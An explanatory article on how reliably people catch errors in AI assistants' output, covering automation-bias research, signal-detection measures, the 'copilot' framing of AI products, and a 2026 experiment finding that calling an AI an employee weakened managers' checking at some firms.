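# Error salience in AI assistants and how reliably people catch their mistakes

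## What does it mean for an error to be visible, and how is catching it measured?

Error salience is how strongly an error, or the chance of one, draws the attention of the person using an AI assistant's output. It matters because assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, make mistakes in otherwise good work, and the usual safeguard is a human reader. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to draft a quarterly report from a spreadsheet. The draft gives revenue growth as 14.2% instead of the spreadsheet's 4.2%, but the rest is accurate and well written. The manager reads the draft through without noticing the error, then signs the report and sends it to the board.

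The error was visible in the trivial sense that the manager's eyes passed over the figure. Whether it was visible in any useful sense depends on which of four meanings of "visible" we use.

### Four senses of "visible"

Some errors can be spotted from the page alone. If a draft lists regional growth rates of 3%, 4% and 5% but puts total growth at 14.2%, an attentive reader can see that the total must be wrong. If the draft had mistakenly put it at 4.7%, the reader would have needed to check the spreadsheet to find the error.

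The interface can also mark passages through uncertainty highlighting, where the system colours or underlines the parts of its output that it estimates are more likely to be wrong. An error is marked if it falls in one of these parts and unmarked otherwise. Because the highlighting depends on the system's estimate, a wrong figure that the system rates as unlikely to be wrong stays unmarked.

Many chat windows have a general warning underneath that the assistant makes mistakes and the user should verify its answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, call this a reliance disclaimer and class it as a low-effort intervention because a developer can attach the same sentence to every answer.

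Last, the user may have seen earlier errors. A manager who caught a bad figure last week remembers it when reading this week's draft. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that people tend to give undue weight to particularly salient experiences. One embarrassing mistake may therefore count for more than a long run of correct reports.

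The important difference between these cues is that an odd-looking total or a highlight directs the reader to a particular spot, whereas a disclaimer or the memory of a bad experience only makes the reader aware that errors occur at some rate.

### Automation bias and overreliance

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, encountered this problem long before chatbots. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley listed saliency, along with workload and reliability, among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. Researchers in the field call the manager's lapse automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system, or to stop looking because it raised no alarm, instead of checking for oneself.

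*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines two forms of it. A commission error is following an automated directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. The manager who accepts 14.2% because the assistant wrote it makes a commission error, while one who accepts it because the highlighting left it uncoloured makes an omission error.

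Skitka measured how often people catch an automated aid's errors in a simplified flight simulator. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced the events. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and people who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for people without it. On another six events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Participants followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Even a sign as plain as a needle in a red zone was not enough for people to catch the errors reliably.

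People using the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for people working alone. An aid can therefore help overall even when its users show automation bias, which is part of why it is hard to argue people out of that bias.

Divided attention explains some of this. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) places complacency in situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as the joystick did. But where people look cannot explain all of it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) note earlier studies in which some people made commission errors after looking at all the information they needed.

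Their own experiment is closer to office work. They gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing scenarios, each with one serious prescribing error. Students missed the error in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the real error and flagged a safe drug instead, students missed the error in 77.8% of scenarios and withheld the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The experimenters had told students beforehand that alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check against a drug reference built into the system.

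Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not nearly enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The review also raises the concern that fluent, assured text from generative models strengthens the bias toward accepting AI suggestions, which it calls plausible but not directly tested in the studies it covers.

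Research on AI assistants more often uses the word overreliance, which means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling or an attitude. The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting output that is right. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output. A measure that counts only how often people reject wrong output will reward a reviewer who rejects everything.

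### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose the manager's report contains 100 statements and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer flags 8 statements, and 6 of those are wrong.

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of the errors present that the reviewer catches: 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of flags that point at real errors: 6 of 8, or 75%. The other 2 flags are false alarms, correct statements that the reviewer took for errors, and since the report holds 90 correct statements the false-alarm rate is 2 in 90, about 2.2%. F1 combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1 by taking their harmonic mean:

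F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean is low when either precision or recall is low. Someone who flags all 100 statements has perfect recall but 10% precision, so their F1 is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because the reviewer above judged 94 statements correctly, but a reviewer who flags nothing would get 90 right.

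F1 cannot distinguish a reviewer who knows more from one who is merely more suspicious. It also changes with error prevalence, the share of outputs that contain an error, even when the reviewer's judgement stays the same.

### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to flag

Signal detection theory separates how visible an error is from how readily a reviewer flags statements. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as when a listener has to decide whether a faint tone sounded. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its later uses, and reviewing an assistant's draft has the same structure. Each statement leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness. Errors leave a stronger impression on average, but some true statements seem more wrong than some false ones.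 The reviewer flags any statement whose impression of wrongness exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

The outcome then depends on how far apart the two sets of impressions lie and on where the reviewer puts the threshold. The theory gives each its own number, in formulas that *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience paper, sets out in their usual form:

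d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the same as recall. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. For the reviewer in the example, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.022) is −2.01, so d′ = 0.25 + 2.01, or about 2.3, and c = −½ (0.25 − 2.01), or about 0.9. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell right statements from wrong ones at all. A c of 0 means no lean either way, and a positive c means a lean towards letting statements pass. This reviewer therefore has fairly good judgement but is reluctant to flag statements.

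A stern warning at the top of the report might make the reviewer more suspicious of everything without giving any hint about which statements are wrong. In the model, d′ would stay at 2.3 and c would fall, say to 0.3. The reviewer would then flag 15 statements, of which 8 are errors and 7 are fine. Recall goes up, with two more errors caught and five more false alarms, and this is worthwhile if a missed error is far worse than a needless check. But the reviewer is no better at telling errors from correct statements, and could have achieved the same result without the warning by deciding to be stricter.

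There is a less happy possibility. The reviewer becomes more suspicious and the extra flags all land on correct statements. Then recall stays at 60%, d′ drops, and a person who is plainly more cautious catches exactly as many errors as before. A table of invented reviewers, all facing the same 10 errors in 100 statements, shows how differently the measures behave:

| Reviewer | Flags | Errors caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 | d′ | c |
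| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 8 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| More suspicious, same judgement | 15 | 8 | 7 | 80% | 53% | 0.64 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| More suspicious, extra flags all misplaced | 14 | 6 | 8 | 60% | 43% | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Better judgement | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

A highlight on the right passages helps readers see where the errors are, so it can raise d′. A disclaimer doesn't give them that information, so one would expect it to move c. It could still raise d′ indirectly if it prompts readers to check the spreadsheet, but the improvement would then come from what they find there.

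The right remedy depends on whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov use the example of quality-control inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, which calls for different remedies from a loss of sensitivity. Bo and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI advice, between a poor overall rate of reliance and an inability to tell when the advice is worth following. They had 400 people answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Three interventions reduced overreliance, as intended, but they generally reduced useful reliance as well. Only one of them, a disclaimer, improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. The general drop in reliance looks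 much like a change in the criterion, c, though Bo and colleagues did not report it that way.

As a check on the arithmetic, d′ can be calculated for the prescribing experiment by pooling the percentages that Lyell and colleagues report and treating a withheld safe drug as a false alarm. This gives roughly 1.5 with no alerts, 3.0 with correct alerts and −1.1 with faulty ones. The last value is negative because the faulty alerts steered students away from the real error and towards a harmless drug. The alerts therefore changed how well students could tell harmful drugs from safe ones, not just how ready they were to object.

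d′ is not assumption-free. It is independent of the criterion only if both sets of impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread, and yes-or-no flags alone cannot show whether they do; for that, reviewers have to rate how sure they are. Small counts are a more practical nuisance. With ten errors in the text, a single extra catch moves d′ from 2.3 to 2.5, and a reviewer with no false alarms at all breaks the formula, since z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers then apply a small correction to the counts.

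### Why trust ratings and agreement rates fall short

Asking people how much they trust the assistant is much easier than planting errors and counting how many they catch. But trust is a state of mind, and Ibrahim and colleagues stress that its relation to reliance is not linear, because people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Skitka's participants thought that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They would have seemed sceptical on a questionnaire, yet they missed far more of the unannounced events than people who had no aid. Lower trust scores after a redesign therefore show that an attitude changed, but not whether the manager now opens the spreadsheet.

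Agreement with the AI is at least a behaviour, but it is a poor measure of error detection. In the table above, the suspicious reviewer with unchanged judgement accepts 85 of the assistant's statements and the one with misplaced flags accepts 86. Their agreement rates are nearly the same, yet one catches 8 errors and the other 6. Agreement also includes every case in which the person would have reached the same answer unaided. To avoid this, some researchers record a first answer before giving the advice, then count how often people switch to the AI's answer or measure how far they move towards it. For example, someone who guesses 500 beans, hears 800 and settles on 650 has moved halfway. These measures isolate the influence of the advice, but they don't show whether following it was wise unless the experimenter scores good and bad advice separately.

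People who use language models often have no first answer of their own to switch from. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a person may accept one claim in a paragraph and reject the next, or accept the general direction and doubt the details, so a single accept-or-reject score is a poor measure of reliance. Counting caught errors is also difficult, because someone has to divide the text into statements and establish which are false. Experimenters can settle this in advance by planting the errors, as Lyell and colleagues did with one per scenario.

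## Why are assistants called copilots, and who is meant to do the checking?

Merriam-Webster defines a copilot as a qualified pilot who assists or relieves the pilot but is not in command. Making Science Public's *From copilot to co-existence* (2026) notes that by 2026 the dictionary's first examples of the word came from articles about AI. AI companies use the word for assistants that draft code, text and spreadsheets, and it implies that the person in command checks the work. If a manager signs a report with the wrong growth rate, the manager is at fault. But an aircraft copilot also does a good deal of checking, and AI copilots leave most of that to the human.

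### How the word reached the office

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, seems to have been the first technology company to call an AI assistant a copilot. In June 2021 it released a preview of GitHub Copilot, which ran on an OpenAI model called Codex and suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed. GitHub (2021) introduced it as an "AI pair programmer", after the practice of two programmers writing code together. The short launch post did not mention mistakes.

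On its product page, *Your AI pair programmer*, at the end of 2022, GitHub headed the testimonials "Flight Reports" and told developers "Don't fly solo". Further down, it admitted that Copilot did not write perfect code and did not test its suggestions, so they might not work or even make sense. It said developers should test, review and vet the code because they were "always in charge". GitHub also compared Copilot to a compiler or a pen, in an answer about who owns the code and who is responsible for it. That comparison is generous, because users accepted only 26% of Copilot's suggestions on average, and programmers don't discard most of what a compiler produces. Many of the rejected suggestions were probably unwanted rather than wrong, though.

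In March 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, "your copilot for work", for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot would sometimes be right and at other times "usefully wrong", but said it would "always put you further ahead". "Usefully wrong" appears in a passage about first drafts in Word, where it makes some sense because a bad opening paragraph can show a writer what a good one should be. It makes much less sense for an incorrect growth rate in a board report. Microsoft relied on users to deal with errors by deciding what to keep, modify or discard. The software would help by noting its limitations, linking to sources and prompting people to review and fact-check.

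By September, Microsoft (2023) was promising a copilot for "any task", and in November it renamed its search chatbot, Bing Chat, Copilot as well. Researchers used the word just as loosely. *Co-audit* (2023), a paper on tools that help people double-check AI output, applied it to any system offering an interactive dialogue with generative AI.

### The case for the metaphor

Sellen and Horvitz (2023), both Microsoft researchers, defend the term in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*. They argue that it describes a partner that works under human direction, converses fluently and shows some initiative towards shared goals. Its skills supplement the pilot's, and it can help monitor the situation and take over tasks when needed. Their first point is that the human remains the pilot, who makes the critical decisions, assigns and withdraws the copilot's tasks, and keeps final responsibility, while the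 AI has a well-defined supporting role.

They concede that human oversight doesn't always improve outcomes, because machines are more accurate at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. They insist on it for the sake of accountability, because someone has to make sure that the decision rests on the best available information and that its implications have been properly considered.

They work for the company that sells the product, but they spend much of their paper warning that automation turns people into monitors, a role people perform poorly. In a classic study, even highly motivated participants struggled to keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. When autopilots arrived, some human-factors specialists asked whether computers should monitor the pilots instead, which is roughly what a spelling checker does for a writer.

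Handover is another problem, because a pilot who has been out of the loop must first work out what the aircraft is doing, often with little time. In 1985 the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on their Boeing 747's autopilot during an engine failure. The pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet.

Skills also fade without use. Airlines deal with this by adding faults to simulator sessions, so that pilots practise diagnosing failures as well as flying by hand. People who review AI drafts for a living rarely get similar training. Sellen and Horvitz suggest a modest version, with tutorials that show new users examples of correct and incorrect output and warn them that overreliance is common.

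Sellen and Horvitz's remaining lesson is about misplaced trust. Early accident analyses found that pilots accepted the autopilot's output blindly (commission errors) or did nothing until it alerted them (omission errors). Skitka later measured both kinds of error in undergraduates. Sellen and Horvitz compare this with the 1977 Tenerife disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history, where the junior crew's reluctance to challenge the KLM captain contributed to the crash.

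### Who checks whom?

Almost all of these lessons concern autopilots. The exception is Tenerife, where the failure was that the people who should have questioned the captain did not press him. An airliner carries two trained pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Both can read the instruments, and the junior one has a duty to speak up.

An AI copilot reverses much of this arrangement. The machine drafts and the human monitors, so the manager is more like a pilot watching an autopilot than a captain with a colleague in the next seat. A human copilot who was unsure of a reading might hesitate or ask to look again, but a language model can write a wrong figure in the same confident prose as a right one. Unless the interface marks the figure as doubtful, the manager gets no such warning. Sellen and Horvitz want designers to provide that warning by giving systems well-calibrated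 confidence in their output and showing users where it is low.

The word "qualified" in the dictionary definition also fits AI assistants poorly. A captain knows what training a copilot has had, and the copilot could land the plane alone. An AI assistant has no licence for the manager to check, and it may handle a difficult summary well but still copy a number wrongly.

Critics suspect that the vagueness suits the companies. The Guardian's John Naughton, quoted on the blog Making Science Public, argues that the metaphor makes dependency and deskilling seem natural while leaving the human nominally in charge. The blog itself complains that "copilot" lets a company sell its AI as autonomous to investors and as subordinate to users and regulators. Such wording may also affect blame. In a 2025 experiment described on the blog, Petersen and Almore found that people held an AI's makers less responsible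 for its mistakes when the AI was presented as an agent. That finding concerns blame after an error and is little help in judging whether anyone would have caught the error.

### What a person loses by not doing the work

Sellen and Horvitz take many of their warnings from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an essay about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

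Operators who control a process by hand have a mental picture of it, made up mostly of predictions and decisions they have already made. This picture takes time to build, and some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who only monitors doesn't build the same picture, and in an emergency must act on very little information.

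The same thing happens on a small scale with the quarterly report. A manager who writes it by hand looks up 4.2% in the spreadsheet and perhaps compares it with last quarter before typing it. If 14.2% appears on the page by accident, it conflicts with what the manager already knows. A manager who receives the finished draft doesn't have that knowledge to compare it with. In signal detection theory, this should lower d′, because errors and correct statements now give more similar impressions.

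Long-term knowledge suffers as well. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A junior analyst who has only ever reviewed AI drafts may similarly lack the memory of past reports that would help them recognize 14.2% as an extraordinary quarter.

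Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the monitoring job. A company installs an automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether the results seem "acceptable". She called this an impossible task. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

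She also wrote about error salience, although she didn't use the term. An automatic controller can camouflage a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. She recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously". When a language model puts a wrong figure in a well-written paragraph, the failure is far from obvious.

The parallel has limits. A control room operator watches a continuous stream in which almost nothing happens, and may have seconds to react. A manager can set a draft aside to open the spreadsheet, so the half-hour limit on attention doesn't apply directly. Bainbridge was also writing about systems whose decisions nobody could check in time, whereas checking one figure in a report takes a minute. People also miss errors when they do the work themselves, which is why publishers employ proofreaders. But the reviewer of a draft still loses context, and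 may have time to check a given figure but no particular reason to look at it.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) updates the argument with studies of people, mostly programmers, using generative tools. It describes how moving from producing work to evaluating it reduces situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to come next. Some programmers in these studies said that working with Copilot felt like proofreading. Others could not use their intuition about where a bug might be, and reworked the generated code or abandoned it. One said of an error that "because this is generated, I don't understand it as well".

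A large volume of output makes checking even harder. Programmers who got many suggestions at once scanned them for familiar keywords and structures. Simkute and colleagues compare these programmers with stock traders whose job changed from making trades to monitoring them. The traders couldn't follow events in real time, so they watched at a more general level and missed more trades. Scanning is a reasonable response to too much output, but it is a poor way to find a wrong number in a well-formed sentence.

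Simkute and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. The bottleneck seems to have been checking whether the generated code was correct. This supports the claim that evaluation is hard work, but Simkute and colleagues are concerned with lost productivity, and task completion and programmers' own accounts don't measure how often people catch mistakes. Many of the studies also date from 2022 or 2023, when the tools were much weaker. Better models make fewer mistakes, but Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the greatest investment in training their human operators.

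### A tool, or a critic

The disagreement over whether a computer should be a partner dates to the 1960s, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026). J.C.R. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend what a person could do, within a system the person controlled. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, sides with Engelbart. He asks designers to stop portraying AI as an autonomous teammate and to build "supertools", which leave no doubt about who is responsible.

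Shneiderman treats automation and human control as two separate scales, whereas designers often assume that more automation means less control. He wants systems that score high on both. A digital camera, for example, handles light and stabilisation automatically but gives the photographer detailed control over the picture.

The camera is a good example partly because its failures, such as blur, are easy to see. A wrong growth rate in a report looks like any other growth rate. To give the manager the same kind of control, a report-writing assistant would have to show where each figure came from. Calling the assistant a tool, as GitHub was already doing with Copilot in 2022, doesn't achieve that.

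Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, think the copilot metaphor describes an aspiration that people's habits undermine. People tend to settle for an answer that is good enough, so they will probably accept an AI draft without much thought if it has no obvious errors.

Their argument applies even when the AI is right. They consider factual hallucinations solvable with the help of better models, links to authoritative tools and co-audit interfaces. They worry more about work without a single right answer. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the point that mattered, and a reader who never opened the original is unlikely to notice. Counting planted errors would also miss this kind of failure.

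Sarkar and colleagues propose designing the AI to challenge its own suggestions, or at least the user. Their prototype helps people shortlist items in a spreadsheet. It suggests criteria and sorts the rows by them, but also adds "provocations", short notes on risks, weaknesses and alternatives. This resembles what the junior crew at Tenerife should have done, and it gives the software a role that the copilot metaphor implied but most products left out. They leave open where, when and in what form provocations should appear. Provocations attached to everything could easily become another disclaimer.

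### From copilot to autopilot

In 2025 and 2026 the products moved further from the idea of a copilot. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025), a study of staff at a US national laboratory, sorted their present and hoped-for uses into copilots and "workflow agents", which automate parts of a job. Such an agent carries out many steps on its own, and the person sees the result.

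GitHub now offers both ways of working under the Copilot name. In the ordinary mode of Copilot's command-line version, the user gives an instruction, sees the response and gives the next one. In "autopilot mode", Copilot works through the steps until it determines that the task is complete. GitHub's *Delegating tasks to Copilot* describes two ways to delegate. The user can give autopilot full permissions and watch its progress, or hand the task to an agent on GitHub's servers, which works in the background and opens a draft pull request, a bundle of proposed changes for someone to review.

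In June 2026 Microsoft also adopted the word "autopilot", introducing a category of agents called Autopilots that are always on, have their own identity and act without needing a prompt each time. Sarkar and colleagues had used the word as a warning two years earlier. Microsoft's account of human control has changed accordingly. In 2023 the company said the user decided what to keep, modify or discard, while an Autopilot works within permissions and policies that the user and the organisation set in advance.

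The first of these agents, Scout, clears scheduling conflicts, drafts replies and follows up on open tasks while its user is away. Business Chief's *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams* (2026) quotes an interview in which Microsoft's Omar Shahine said, "Your company essentially hires your assistant." Access is still limited, and Microsoft does not expect a public beta before mid-2027. But the language of employment is spreading, and some firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts.

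What GitHub expects of users has hardly changed since 2022. As of July 2026, its *Application card* for Copilot agents holds users responsible for validating the cloud agent's responses and tells them to review all of its output thoroughly before merging. GitHub warns about overreliance, which it attributes mainly to mistakes that are hard to detect, and advises people to use the agent "as a tool, not a replacement". Copilot can also review code, but GitHub says it may miss real problems and report ones that don't exist, so a human should review the code carefully as well.

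Users can now have more to review, and may have seen less of the work as it was done. In 2022, Copilot suggested a line or function in a file the developer had open and was thinking about. Now its agent can produce a finished set of changes to code that the developer may not have looked at that day. The reviewer also has more help than before, since the agent can run tests and scans its new code for security flaws, and GitHub links each change to a session log. In the project's history, GitHub names Copilot as the author of those changes and the human who started the task as co-author.

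## Does the role given to an assistant change how carefully people check its work?

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether calling an AI an employee affects how well managers check its work. They found no effect on average, but the label made checking noticeably worse among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, ran the study with three researchers at Boston Consulting Group. She came across the idea at a conference in October 2025, where two human-resources executives recommended treating AI agents as employees to raise productivity (Infobae, *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA*, 2026).

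They use "AI employee" to mean an agent with a standing role in the organisation, which might include set tasks, access to data and some authority to act. The software is often the same as in any other agent. Their invented example, Heath Ledger, handles a finance department's invoices. It matches invoices to purchase orders, writes approval memos and gets monthly performance reviews. It can take small steps alone, but a human manager must approve every payment, so the company still depends on the manager reading the memo properly.

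Presenting AI as an employee or teammate is no longer rare. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance, and 31% said their leadership did this, while 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. The respondents came from a professional expert network and about 80% of them used language models at least weekly, so the figures may be higher than for managers in general.

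### Same drafts, different authors

In January 2026, shortly after the survey, 857 of these managers took part in the experiment. HR managers reviewed five job descriptions and finance managers reviewed five budget documents, all with planted errors. They had 20 minutes to review as many as possible and could highlight, flag or comment on anything that looked wrong. According to the website The State of Brand, one job description asked for more than ten years' experience for an entry-level post, and one budget said a contract would cut costs when the attached spreadsheet showed them rising. A careful reader could catch both errors without any outside source.

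Wiles and colleagues showed all the managers in each field the same documents, but randomly assigned them to one of three stories about who had written the drafts. One group read that the drafts came from an AI tool they had recently started using. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The last group read much the same about Alex, a human employee recently hired from another company.

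The main measure was F1, calculated across all the documents a manager reviewed. Wiles and colleagues dropped 44 managers who failed an attention check, which left 813. They could calculate F1 for 713 of them, because the other 100 submitted no reviewed documents or flagged nothing.

### No difference on average

Managers who thought they were checking a tool's work had an average F1 of 0.48. Labeling the work as an AI employee's lowered this by 0.004, and labeling it as a human employee's changed it by about 0.001. The AI-employee estimate has a standard error of 0.019, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.04 to +0.03, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. Wiles and colleagues found no significant average effect on their other main outcomes either.

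Managers caught only about 41% of the errors under the tool label, so they had room to do better or worse, and perfect checking doesn't explain this result.

Some managers may have missed or forgotten who was said to have drafted the documents. When asked afterwards, 76% of the tool group and about 89% of the AI-employee group answered correctly. A label has a smaller average effect when some readers miss or forget it. But companies that rename their software will also have inattentive managers, so the smaller effect may be more realistic.

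The AI-employee label did change one attitude across the whole sample. The share of managers who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee rose 11 points, from 58%. Asking only about comfort would have suggested that the label mattered, even though managers caught the same share of errors with or without it.

### Firms that already list AI agents

Wiles and colleagues expected the label "your AI employee" to matter mainly where people had reason to take it seriously. Managers have more reason to do so at a firm that lists AI agents on its organizational chart, where the label describes an arrangement they may see every day, than at a firm where they encounter it only in the survey.

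They therefore split the sample by whether the manager's firm listed AI agents on a chart. The table gives the effect of the AI-employee label compared with the tool label, with the tool-label average in brackets.

| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on chart | AI agents on chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | −0.004 (0.48) | +0.015 (0.49) | −0.069 (0.44) |
| Recall, in points | −0.4 (41%) | +1.5 (42%) | −7.1 (37%) |
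| Precision, in points | −2.6 (70%) | −1.2 (71%) | −7.7 (70%) |
| Requests for further review at a cost, in points | +2.6 (46%) | −3.1 (45%) | +22.1 (50%) |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself, in points | −1.7 (59%) | +0.5 (62%) | −9.3 (51%) |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system, in points | +3.2 (14%) | +1.7 (12%) | +8.4 (19%) |

At firms with AI agents on the chart, managers' F1 fell by about 16% of its starting value. The human-employee label caused no such fall. If anything, F1 rose by about 0.05 when managers at these firms thought a person had written the drafts, although that estimate is noisy.

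Recall and precision were both lower under the AI-employee label than under the tool label. For every 100 planted errors, the averages correspond to about 53 flags under the tool label (37 correct, 16 false alarms) and about 48 under the AI-employee label (30 correct, 18 false alarms). If managers had only become more reluctant to flag things, false alarms should have fallen along with correct flags. The pattern looks more like a drop in d′, the ability to tell errors from correct statements, as one would expect from people reading less carefully. However, the precision result is uncertain because the fall at these firms does not differ significantly from the change at other firms.

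### Less checking, more requests for help

After the review, Wiles and colleagues asked the managers whether they wanted someone else to look at the documents. When a second review carried no penalty, nearly everyone said yes. The researchers then asked again with tickets at stake. Managers who asked for a second review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers who declined kept the tickets they had.

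At firms that list AI agents on their organizational chart, half of the managers made this choice when the AI was called a tool, compared with about 72% when it was called an employee. Wiles sees this as managers passing the work along. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

That may be right, but the bet's design also allows a kinder reading. Managers at these firms caught 37% of errors on average even under the tool label, so most of them probably stood to gain from asking for help. Wiles and colleagues also measured how often managers made the right choice given their own performance, and at these firms the AI-employee label raised that share by about 17 percentage points. These managers had done a worse job, and many seem to have known it, or at least acted as if they did.

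Whether the company ends up with more errors depends on the second reviewer, and the experiment didn't include one. A rough calculation suggests that the manager's lower catch rate and the extra reviews could cancel out. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the manager misses. Under the tool label, the manager catches 37% of the errors and asks for a second review half the time, so together they catch about 49%. Under the AI-employee label, the manager catches 30% and asks for a second review 72% of the time, so the total is again about 49%, but the company pays for more reviews.

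This probably overestimates how much the second reviewer catches, because errors that one person misses tend to be harder for the next person to catch too. If the second reviewer also believes that an AI employee wrote the draft, and therefore catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total drops to about 45%.

### How solid is the subgroup result?

The subgroup is small: if 23% of the final sample worked at firms with AI agents on the chart, it has about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label. Wiles and colleagues draw 90% confidence intervals in their figures, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and so more likely to exclude zero.

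The more demanding test is whether the label's effect differs between the two kinds of firm. For F1, the difference is −0.084 (standard error 0.039), and the 95% interval of about −0.16 to −0.01 only just excludes zero. The evidence is much stronger for requests for review, where the difference is 25 points, with an interval from about 8 to 42. The differences in assigned responsibility are not significant at the 5% level.

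It also matters whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance. Preregistration means recording the planned analysis before collecting the data, so that researchers can't try many comparisons and report only the one that worked. The public registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and the characteristics used to balance the groups but doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public. Heil (2026), in a blog post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, discusses a newer version of the paper and says this split was not the primary one the researchers had preregistered.

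Wiles and colleagues also split the managers by daily AI use, by whether they worked in technology and by firm size. None of these splits produced the same pattern, which they take as evidence that the chart isn't just a stand-in for enthusiasm about AI or for being a large company. That is a fair point, but counting the chart, they looked at four splits. If none of the four mattered and the splits were independent, there would still be roughly a 12% chance of at least one F1 difference this strong. The same calculation for requests for review gives less than 2%.

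In the result's favour, managers answered the question about charts before they saw any label, so the label can't have influenced who ended up in the subgroup. The researchers also had a reason to expect the split to matter.

The statistical model probably overstates the effect a little. It treats the gap between the tool and human labels as the same at both kinds of firm, so the baseline on the chart for firms with AI agents partly reflects managers who were checking Alex's work, and who did rather well and asked for less help. A direct comparison with the tool label alone would probably show a somewhat smaller fall in F1 than 0.07 and a smaller rise in requests for review.

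The same model underlies the claim that managers oversee AI employees differently from human ones. In their appendix, Wiles and colleagues rerun the model with the human label as the reference point, and the key difference is again −0.084. Changing the reference point can't change that number, so the appendix adds no new evidence of a difference.

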